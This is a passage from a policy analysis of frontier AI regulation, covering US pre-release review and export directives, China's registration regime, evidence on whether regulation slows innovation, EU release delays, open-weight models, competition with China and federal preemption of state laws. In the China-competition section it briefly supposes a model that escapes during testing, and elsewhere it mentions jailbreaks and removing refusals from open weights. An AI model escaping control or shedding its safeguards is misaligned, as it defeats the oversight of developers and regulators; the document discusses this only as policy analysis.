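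The two delays in June were short, but officials were dealing with only two companies and had strong political reasons to hurry. Under a permanent system they would have to review every qualifying model, including minor updates. They would also have more incentive to delay a model than to approve it, because the public would blame them for approving one that caused a disaster but would rarely notice the benefits lost by holding one back.

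A more serious objection is that officials could use this power for political reasons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export directive in June. This does not prove that the directive was a punishment, but no company should have to wonder whether such an order is one. Dario Amodei had argued that month for a government power to block dangerous models, along with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

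The June interventions happened without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one would not remove this danger. A statute with published criteria, written reasons and quick appeals would leave officials less room to favour or punish a company. But it would also make routine a kind of intervention that is now unusual and embarrassing, and a hostile administration could do a lot of damage by delaying reviews without ever formally refusing anything. A deadline after which the developer may proceed is therefore an important safeguard.

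Expertise is scarce, and CAISI needed OpenAI's own engineers on hand while it tested GPT-5.6. Bullock argues that the government cannot build regulatory skill in days or months, so it should start building it before it needs strict rules. This is a good argument for making testing compulsory before making the results binding, because a mistaken evaluation does less damage when it is only advice.

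Requiring approval can also protect established companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the established companies at the White House meeting in August knew the framework's terms while much of the industry did not, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. A 30-day wait costs a rich developer some sales, but a start-up with ten months of cash would use up a tenth of it. Rivals could also abuse the system by reporting exaggerated dangers shortly before a launch. Limiting approval to the few most capable models would spare most small companies, and published criteria would help the rest.

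Foreign models are the hardest problem. Washington can bar a Chinese company from selling a model in the United States, but it can't remove weights that people have already downloaded. If Kimi K2.7 could produce the same attack code as Fable, withdrawing Fable did little to stop anyone who wanted that code. Stopping an American model is more useful when it can do something that no foreign model can, because the delay gives defenders time to prepare. Examiners should therefore assess how much danger a model adds to that posed by models already available.

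These arguments support requiring government approval before a developer publishes the weights of a model more dangerous than any already available. For models that stay on the developer's computers, the government could instead require testing and be able to delay a release briefly, subject to appeal. That would give much of the same protection and do less damage when officials made mistakes.

### What prior approval does in China

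China has required something close to a licence for public AI services since August 2023. A company that offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules exempt research and internal business use. Registration is formally a filing, but in practice a company needs the regulator's acceptance before launch.

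Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The limit on refusals is sensible, because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse almost everything.

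Even with numbers like these, approval was unpredictable. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Chinese AI company who said its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company had to guess what to change, and the process took months. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, though for part of that time it was waiting for the rules themselves.

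Registration did not stop the industry from growing. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and DeepSeek released its R1 model the following month. This is good evidence that a country can require approval for public services and still produce models close to the frontier. Approval may still have slowed Chinese companies, since nobody knows how quickly they would have moved without it.

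China's system is much weaker evidence that approval prevents catastrophes. The 31 risks it covers are mostly about political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, so a model could pass while being able to help someone design a weapon. The system also applies to services, so a Chinese developer can still publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Chinese companies learned to satisfy the tests, and American companies would probably do the same, so a licence would protect the public only against the dangers its tests measured.

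## Does regulation slow AI progress?

At a Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. People who say that regulation "stifles progress" may mean any of at least five things, and each would leave different evidence.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Compliance takes money and staff | Compliance costs that are large next to a company's research budget |
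| Approval delays releases | Finished models that wait for a regulator, or reach regulated markets late for no other reason |
| Rules shut out small firms | Fewer new companies, or companies that stop growing just below a threshold |
| Research changes direction | Patents, papers or hiring that shift towards what a rule rewards |
| Development moves abroad | Laboratories or investors that leave, while similar places without the rule gain them |

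If a chatbot reaches Italy two months after it reaches Texas, Italians lose two months of use, but research on the next model continues. A rule that delayed the next training run would slow progress for everyone.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), the most relevant estimate for frontier models, put the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. For a $100 million model, that is $70,000 to $1.34 million. The estimate assumed the strictest requirements then under negotiation, but it came out before lawmakers finalized the AI Act, and well before the Code of Practice specified its external evaluations and Model Reports. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules at the time. Even if the true cost were five times the highest estimate, it would be less than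 7% of the total investment.

Critics of the Act often cite much higher costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get round the Act, cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or as much as 17% of development costs. These figures come from 2021 estimates for high-risk applications such as recruitment software. The 17% was for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, so it amounted to about €29,000. A €400,000 cost could hurt a small software company, but it is roughly 0.05% of a $1 billion budget.

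There seems to be no public estimate of what California's S.B. 53 or New York's RAISE Act costs a developer. As a rough calculation, suppose a company needs ten people to write its framework, reports and summaries, at $500,000 each including overheads. That is $5 million a year, or at most 1% of revenue for any company large enough to be required to write a framework. The choice of staff may matter more than the money. If all ten come from a team of 50 safety researchers, the company loses a fifth of its safety research, while its work on capabilities doesn't slow.

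Delaying a model's release can cost a developer far more than paperwork. The next table uses invented figures to compare a $5 million yearly audit with a four-week delay to a new model at two companies. The smaller company expects the model to bring in $200 million a year, and the larger one expects $2 billion.

| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yearly spending | $1 billion | $10 billion |
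| Audit, and share of spending | $5 million (0.5%) | $5 million (0.05%) |
| Four-week delay, and share of spending | $15 million (1.5%) | $154 million (1.5%) |

An audit costs about the same whatever a company earns, so the expense becomes trivial as the company grows. A delay costs more as the company grows, and here it costs the larger developer 31 times as much as the audit. This may partly explain why OpenAI supports outside reviews and compulsory testing, while its blueprint for Congress would not let the government block a release. The delay figures are too high if customers wait for the model, and too low if they switch permanently to a rival.

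### French firms just below a threshold

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and take on other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to test whether labour regulation discourages companies from innovating. Their data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank.

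They first compared firms of different sizes and found that the share that innovated dipped sharply just below 50 employees. They also looked at what happened when demand grew in a firm's export markets for reasons it did not control, since firms just below the threshold might differ from others in ways unrelated to the regulation. Firms normally respond to such growth by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

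The economists then put these results into a model of the whole economy. They estimated that the regulation acts like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduces innovation by about 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The dip was observed directly in the data, but the 5.7% estimate also depends on the model being right.

The loss was confined to incremental patents. A firm that is going to pass 50 employees anyway has a reason to try an innovation big enough to take it well beyond that threshold. But in a 2014 comparison between countries, Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney found that strict employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. In 2022, Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues found that many French companies recorded at 49 employees were under-reporting their staff, which suggests that the threshold held back real growth less than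 official company sizes imply.

This evidence applies to AI mainly for companies near a regulatory threshold. A French firm may avoid hiring a 50th employee because that hire triggers a whole set of duties. A developer that spends $10 billion a year will not shrink to avoid a $5 million audit. But a company planning a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it by 5% and avoid all the American frontier laws, and one with $49 million in revenue over three years could delay a product launch to stay out of the FRONTIER Act's audit tier. Phasing duties in gradually would weaken both incentives.

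### Investors and apps after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Economists have studied it more than any other recent technology regulation, partly because it took effect across the EU on the same day.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture investment in the EU with investment in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the regulation took effect. The deals came from two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. European ventures got fewer deals and less money, with the largest declines among new companies, data-related companies and those selling to consumers. A press release from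 DCI, which funded the research, reported falls of 26.1% in the monthly number of deals and 33.8% in the average amount raised per deal.

Comparing Europe with the US can exaggerate the damage. Suppose each has 100 deals and 10 move from Europe to the US. Europe then has 90 and the US has 110, a gap of 20, although Europe lost only 10. The study also covered only the first year or so, when nobody knew how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

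Later work by some of the same economists partly supports this. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and turned to ventures closer to home. They partly made up for this by joining deals led by Europeans. A revised version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) adds that Americans became less likely to lead a deal or invest alone. This is some evidence that regulation can drive investment abroad. It is probably a poor guide to investment in the leading AI companies, whose backers are putting in billions and can afford legal advice on the rules. It is more relevant to a start-up that hopes to become a frontier developer and needs foreign investment.

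The reported effects on apps were even larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave, and that the entry of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, but it is hard to predict which new apps will become popular, so a fall in entry also prevents some future hits. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that the law reduced app use and the value consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run.

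Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and left out an important variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps left because of the GDPR. A third of the apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, but Google could have been removing old or low-quality apps at the same time. A good control group is hard to find, because the law covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer lives.

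"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google Play to exit the market. But the GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as to Google, while frontier AI laws exempt nearly everyone. Audits won't cause a similar share of the five frontier developers to close. The finding is more relevant to the thousands of companies that adapt other people's models, and lawmakers should consider it before extending frontier duties to them.

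### What happens when products need approval

Unlike those economists, Ariel Dora Stern studied a rule that makes companies wait for permission. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examined how long American regulators took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first device of a new kind spent 34% longer in review than later ones, or about seven months. Stern estimated that a delay that long added at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were also less likely to introduce the first device of a new kind.

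This is the best analogy for a licence to release a frontier model, since the first model with a new ability would also arrive before examiners had good tests for it. The same delay would do more harm in AI, where seven months can be most of a model's commercial life. Stern also found that the delays were mostly unrelated to how novel the technology was, and that approval was considerably faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines. If that holds for AI, a government could avoid much of the delay by publishing such guidelines before it starts reviewing models.

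### Regulation that helped

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt companies to find better methods, and that the savings sometimes exceed the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is only that regulation causes some innovation, while the strong version is that companies end up better off.

The weak version has good support. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre found in 2016 that the EU's carbon market had raised low-carbon innovation at regulated companies by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patenting. This change in the direction of research was intended. Evidence for the strong version is mixed. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected in 1995 that most environmental rules cost companies more than they save them, because companies looking for profit should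 usually find such savings without being forced to.

Labour law is a less obvious example. Aghion and colleagues cite research by Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian, who found that American states' protections against dismissal increased innovation. Employees may put more into a risky project if the company can't fire them once it has the results. But David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler had earlier compared states using the same differences in law, and found that employment and productivity fell. A rule can therefore lead to more patents and still make companies less efficient.

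Regulation can also help by raising trust. The legal scholar Ariel Katz argues that drug companies benefit from having to prove their drugs work, because doctors could not otherwise tell good drugs from useless ones and would pay less for both. A hospital choosing an AI model has a similar problem, and a credible audit might make it more willing to buy. Nobody has yet shown that frontier AI rules have this effect, and the market for AI has grown very fast without them.

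The weak Porter hypothesis probably applies to frontier developers. Without regulation, they have too little reason to pay for safeguards that mostly benefit other people, so a rule could move research towards them. One example is the classifier that Anthropic trained to get Fable back after the June directive. Rules can also push research in a bad direction, as Jared Kaplan of Anthropic warned about a limit based on perplexity.

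### AI products that reached Europe late

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best data on release dates. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the US. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU.

GovAI tentatively identifies regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. Most of these involved data protection law, especially whether a company may train a model on personal data. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

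The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. In the EU, this happened only with Claude 3 Opus, whose web version arrived 71 days late while the model ranked first on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but European developers could build applications on it from the start. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, so the law's wording doesn't explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. *AI at Risk in the EU* likewise attributes the delays to the way the EU implements the GDPR, not to regulation in general. This fits Stern's finding about medical devices and suggests that regulators could shorten delays without weakening privacy.

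GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. That is only mildly reassuring, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during just ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Still, delays had been getting rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies withheld no publicly released model from Europe. Europeans lost access to Fable in June because of American export controls.

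Companies don't always give the real reason for a delay. CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on Europe, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of holding products back to make a political point, while the companies insist they are being careful. The record sometimes supports the companies, as when Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish data protection regulator raised concerns.

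Apple and the European Commission disagree about whether regulation delayed Siri AI, Apple's new assistant. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not ship the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to open those devices to rival assistants (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). A Commission spokesman told reporters that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", since nothing in the law stops Apple from introducing new products (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). An earlier set of Apple's AI features was also delayed in the EU, arriving in April 2025 after coming out elsewhere in October 2024 (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026).

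The Digital Markets Act probably contributed to the delay of Siri AI in Europe. Apple planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Mac computers, which the Act's special duties do not cover. If the AI Act or the GDPR had been the obstacle, the Mac version should have had the same problem. This doesn't settle whether Apple could have complied with the Digital Markets Act in time. Apple also delayed Siri AI in China, according to *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026).

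Delays have continued since enforcement of the AI Act began. Axios reported that Meta announced its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the agent's arrival in the EU on 7 December. The three-month gap could come from regulation, translation or an ordinary staged launch. Telling whether the Act has made a difference would require many such cases and a comparison with countries outside the EU.

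Surveys of small companies suggest a bigger problem. The App Association, a trade group, reports that six in ten small technology firms in the EU and UK had faced delayed access to frontier models, and that the average firm lost between €94,000 and €322,000 a year from delayed models and launches. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of the group's funding. The figures are also self-reported. They need not contradict GovAI's 11%, because one late release can affect thousands of firms. But 44% of the American firms surveyed also reported regulatory delays, compared with nearly 60% in Europe, according to Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, so Europe's stricter rules can explain at most the difference of about 16 percentage points.

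Early research on whether the AI Act has reduced investment has produced mixed results. Simply comparing investment in Europe and the US since 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, would be misleading because ChatGPT set off a large investment boom in American AI companies in 2022. Europe also lagged in AI before it had an AI law. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* lists more immediate obstacles, including fragmented capital markets, energy costs, and difficulty keeping talent and getting computing power.

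Frontier developers have shown little sign of moving to escape regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Moving would do little to help a developer avoid the Act unless it also gave up its European customers, because the Act applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

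### Why light rules can still protect large companies

A rule that costs a large company almost nothing can still give that company an advantage if compliance takes a larger share of its smaller rivals' spending. Alder and Cedar, two of the invented developers used to show how the thresholds work, would both need a yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act. Alder spends an average of $4.7 billion a year on AI development, and Cedar spends $667 million. If each audit costs $5 million, Alder would pay about 0.1% of its spending and Cedar about 0.75%, a share roughly seven times as large.

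That still won't keep Cedar out of the market, since chips cost it a hundred times more than auditors do. Established companies have bigger advantages that are harder to price. They helped write the frameworks that legislators copied, so the law already fits the way they work. Their staff know the officials and can ask what a vague word means before they have to act on it. Customers may also prefer a supplier that looks safe from legal trouble.

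The GDPR gave large companies an advantage of this kind. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, received visitors' data from websites. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated because websites were more likely to drop small suppliers. Websites wanted to reduce their legal risk, so they kept suppliers they knew, such as Google, although the law did not tell them to favor large companies.

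Unlike the GDPR, frontier AI laws put their heaviest duties on the largest companies. Alder would have to pay for an independent verification organization as well as an auditor, and Cedar would not. A company below the thresholds gets a small advantage over both. The risk of protecting incumbents is therefore greatest if legislators lower the thresholds without reducing the duties, or if they require approval. A small company has less cash to cover its expenses while it waits for approval.

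### Open-weight developers

Many common safety duties depend on the developer still controlling the model. A company that runs its own model can monitor users, block a new jailbreak or turn the model off. An open-weight developer can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights, and that person can train away the model's refusals fairly cheaply. A duty to correct a dangerous model within 48 hours would be hard for OpenAI to meet, but an open-weight developer could not meet it at all.

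The EU tries to allow for this by exempting developers of open-source models from some of the AI Act's transparency duties, unless their model poses systemic risk (TechRepublic). The most capable open models, which compete with the leading closed ones, therefore don't qualify. When Meta announced its Muse Wonder model in October 2026, it had not said whether it would release the weights. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that this choice would determine how the company files in Europe.

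Most people who publish models are far too small for the frontier duties to apply to them, but the law can still confuse them. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how publishers on Hugging Face referred to the AI Act up to 3 September 2026. Of 1,394 model descriptions and similar pages that mentioned it, 1,128 mostly stated who was responsible for complying, without explaining how. A few publishers argued that the Act did not apply to them, partly because they misunderstood it. This suggests that small developers need short, clear guidance more than further duties. It does not show that the Act stopped anyone from publishing, and some publishers may comply without mentioning it.

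Heavy rules on open weights would also affect competition. Start-ups and universities use open models because they can adapt them without paying a rival or asking its permission. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there was not enough evidence to restrict open weights and that the government should monitor their risks instead. Models like Mythos have since strengthened the case for requiring approval to publish the weights of a model more dangerous than any already available. Restricting a model that is no more dangerous than those people can already download would hurt open developers and protect almost no one.

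### Competition with China

A common argument against American AI rules is that complying with them would slow American companies and let China overtake the United States. OpenAI made a version of this argument in March 2025, when it told the White House that America's lead was narrowing and that a patchwork of state laws could undermine it. On this view, if Chinese developers were also less careful, American rules would make the world more dangerous too. CSIS treats competition with other countries, like innovation, as something governments have to weigh against safety.

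The argument depends on how much a rule slows development. Publishing a framework takes a few people's time. A four-week review before public release would delay sales, but the developer could go on using the model internally and training its successor, so its research would hardly slow. If the review held up training instead, a company that did three major runs a year, one after another, would lose 12 weeks a year. In June 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the open-weight developers kept up their pace, they would close that gap in about a year and a half. So the argument is strong against licences for training and much weaker against tests before release, and it has almost no force against disclosure.

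Defenders of regulation reply that Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier while facing rules too, including a requirement since 2023 to register public AI services. Those rules do little about catastrophic risk, however. Defenders also argue that American companies have more computing power, largely because the US restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and that relaxing a reporting duty would affect the race far less than relaxing those restrictions.

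Some safety rules help America stay ahead. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, China would immediately match its capabilities. A company in a hurry has a reason to skimp on security, so a binding security standard could protect America's lead better than developing models a few weeks faster.

One of the main benefits of a lead over China is time to fix safety problems. An American developer that is four months ahead can take a month to fix a model that escapes during testing and still be three months ahead. Officials who rule out every such delay because China is close behind give up that benefit. This argument holds only while the lead is comfortable. If the lead shrank to two weeks, even a short delay could erase it, and the government would need either Chinese cooperation or much better evidence that the delay was necessary.

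If American rules discouraged companies from publishing model weights, developers in India or Brazil who wanted a free model to adapt would probably choose a Chinese one. American regulators would then have even less influence over how its makers had tested it.

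## State, national and overlapping rules

The cost of a safety rule also depends on how many governments write their own version. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have frontier AI laws, and members of Congress have proposed several more. If Congress passes one, it will have to decide what happens to the state laws.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can write a rule that replaces state law on a subject, often called a ceiling, or it can set a minimum and let states demand more, often called a floor. Even if a statute does not address preemption, courts can set aside a state law when a company could not obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

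### One incident, two deadlines

Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York kept its 72-hour deadline. Alder, the invented company with a popular assistant, learns of an incident at noon on 1 March.

If the federal law replaces state law, Alder reports only to the federal government and has until 16 March. If the federal law is a minimum, Alder must also report to New York by noon on 4 March. It would probably write one report and send it to both governments that day, 12 days before the federal deadline. When federal law is only a minimum, the strictest state's rules tend to determine what developers do nationwide.

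If the federal deadline were 24 hours instead, New York's rule would only make Alder send a second copy. States can remove even that burden. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) mentions an option to defer to federal law or guidance. California can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least about as strict as its own, and developers may then follow that rule instead.

### From moratorium to minimum

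In 2025, Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that would not have replaced them with federal safety rules. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. By November, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering another attempt.

President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and, as CSIS describes it, outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The government has to convince a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there is no federal statute on frontier AI. The constitutional argument is also difficult, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's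 rules on pork even though nearly all the farms they affected were in other states.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress do what the order could not and preempt existing and future "cumbersome state AI laws" through a light national framework.

The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, would have imposed federal safety duties and, in return, displaced for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before release, including choosing training objectives and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) wrote that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws.

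Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), thinks a court would probably have read the clause more broadly than that. For example, a state law requiring companies to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm in teenagers would dictate a training objective, even though it would have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its preemption.

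July's FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause. According to Rep. Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases, so the chatbot law would survive.

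Read literally, the clause would let a state require developers to be able to shut down a model, since that duty is not about transparency, audits or incident reports. Oddly, the state could not require faster incident reports. The word "new" is also confusing, because the sponsors aimed the clause at three existing laws.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The outline of the SAFE AI Act came out the same day. Neither bill would displace stronger state laws, nor would Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

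### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and his co-authors consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also require human oversight and limit how fast a developer's capabilities or resources grew, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

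Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. Since the bill leaves stronger state laws in place, developers would still have duties under those laws in the meantime. Opposition to preemption extends beyond Democrats. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, praised it for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

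| Text | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Threatens lawsuits and loss of funding | In force |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Would replace existing and future state AI laws | Congress has not enacted them |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Would replace laws on model development for three years | The FRONTIER Act took its place |
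| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would bar new state duties in three areas | In committee until it lapses on 3 January |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Would keep stronger state laws | No Republican sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Would keep stronger state laws | Discussion draft, published on 2 December |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Would keep stronger state laws | Needs a new start in January |

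The midterm elections changed the bargaining over preemption. Jay Obernolte, the original FRONTIER Act's lead Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and accepted safety rules in exchange for preemption. He has not formally signed on to the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. From January the Democrats can bring a bill to a vote without offering that trade. But President Trump wants preemption and can veto a bill that lacks it. The Democrats don't have enough seats to override a veto on their own, so preemption could easily return as a condition of his signature.

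### How much do the state laws conflict?

Supporters of a single national rule argue that consistent standards support innovation and reduce fragmentation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Ripon Advance reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also presented uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules.

Bullock calls the transparency duties in the three state laws substantially identical, and KPMG suggests the laws could become a de facto national standard. They differ in deadlines, fees, penalties and who receives the reports, but none of their main duties requires a developer to break another state's law. A company can publish one framework for all three states and report every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline. Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, is the largest additional duty.

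The cost of duplication depends on how many laws apply and how much separate work each requires. As a rough estimate, if complying with one law costs about $5 million a year and each additional similar law requires one more employee at $500,000, three laws would cost $6 million a year and fifty would cost $29.5 million. The cost of fifty laws would be about 6% of revenue for a company just above the states' $500 million threshold, but only 0.5% for Alder, which has $6 billion in revenue. If all fifty states instead required their own $5 million audits, the total would be $250 million, or half the smaller company's revenue.

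The cost argument is weak against the present laws but would be much stronger if developers faced many separate audits or tests. States could prevent most of the added cost by accepting each other's audits. Federal requirements may also overlap with state ones. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It would make sense for Illinois to accept the same auditor's work if it covered the same question.

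A better argument for a national rule is that developers train one model for the whole country. They can hardly train a separate version for each state, so if California, with about 12% of Americans, set a strict rule on training, it would also affect customers in Texas, who can't vote there. The argument is much weaker against disclosure rules, since Texans lose nothing when a company has to publish its framework.

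The federal government also has more expertise than the states. Bullock points out that Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, so its audits will depend on phrases such as "demonstrated competence". New York's regulator has some rulemaking power but is a financial services department. He adds that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" framework, which the state has no realistic way to improve. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards, and federal testers can use classified intelligence. But CAISI's budget is only $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so the federal government would still have to build much of this capacity.

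This is a strong argument for passing a federal law, but not for stopping states from adding to it. Expertise also achieves little if officials don't want to use it, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general receive developers' reports if they chose, and sue for the federal penalties. Enforcement of a single national rule would then not have depended entirely on one administration.

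### Experiments and protection

Defenders of state authority often call the states laboratories for policy. CSIS describes them as test beds for AI policy, and the record partly supports this. Illinois added audits to California's approach, and some transparency provisions in the Great American AI Act come almost word for word from California's S.B. 53.

Such experiments are harder to run on frontier AI, however, because every state regulates the same few companies. If Alder reports all its incidents within 72 hours to satisfy New York, nobody learns whether California's 15-day deadline would have worked as well. States can still learn whether a law is workable and where its wording fails. California's definition of an incident apparently did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and other legislatures can now write a better one.

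The stronger argument is that states can act when Congress doesn't. The ten-year moratorium could have blocked all three state frontier laws until 2035, and Congress had not passed a frontier law of its own by early December 2026.

ARI (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders in September that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They want a strong federal minimum that states can exceed. Bullock would accept more preemption. He thinks Congress could make a very reasonable compromise by replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with robust federal rules on the same subjects. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

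Steinhauser's test is good, but Congress would have to apply it to each duty and each kind of developer. The July FRONTIER Act easily meets the test on incident reports, because it covers a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, but it does less well on which developers it covers. Suppose a company trains a model above the compute threshold, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development in three years. California, New York and Illinois would require it to publish a framework, but the federal bill would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion. If the bill displaced the state duty, the public would lose that protection without a federal replacement.

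Timing can create the same problem. In its markup of OpenAI's blueprint for Congress, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that preemption takes effect quickly, while evaluation methods and a supply of qualified assessors take years to develop. States could lose their laws before the federal ones work. Congress could avoid this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. For instance, if the federal government were late to license verifiers, Illinois's audits would continue.

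### One framework for America and Europe

A developer that sells in both the United States and the EU could write a single safety framework, because the basic measures are the same in both. The framework would have to cover the EU's broader list of risks, which includes harmful manipulation. The developer could give European officials the full version and publish a redacted one.

Alder's lawyers might advise against using one compliance document for both the EU and California. California can penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a promise Alder made to comply with EU rules might expose it to a lawsuit there. Companies therefore have a reason to keep separate compliance documents even when the safety work behind them is the same.

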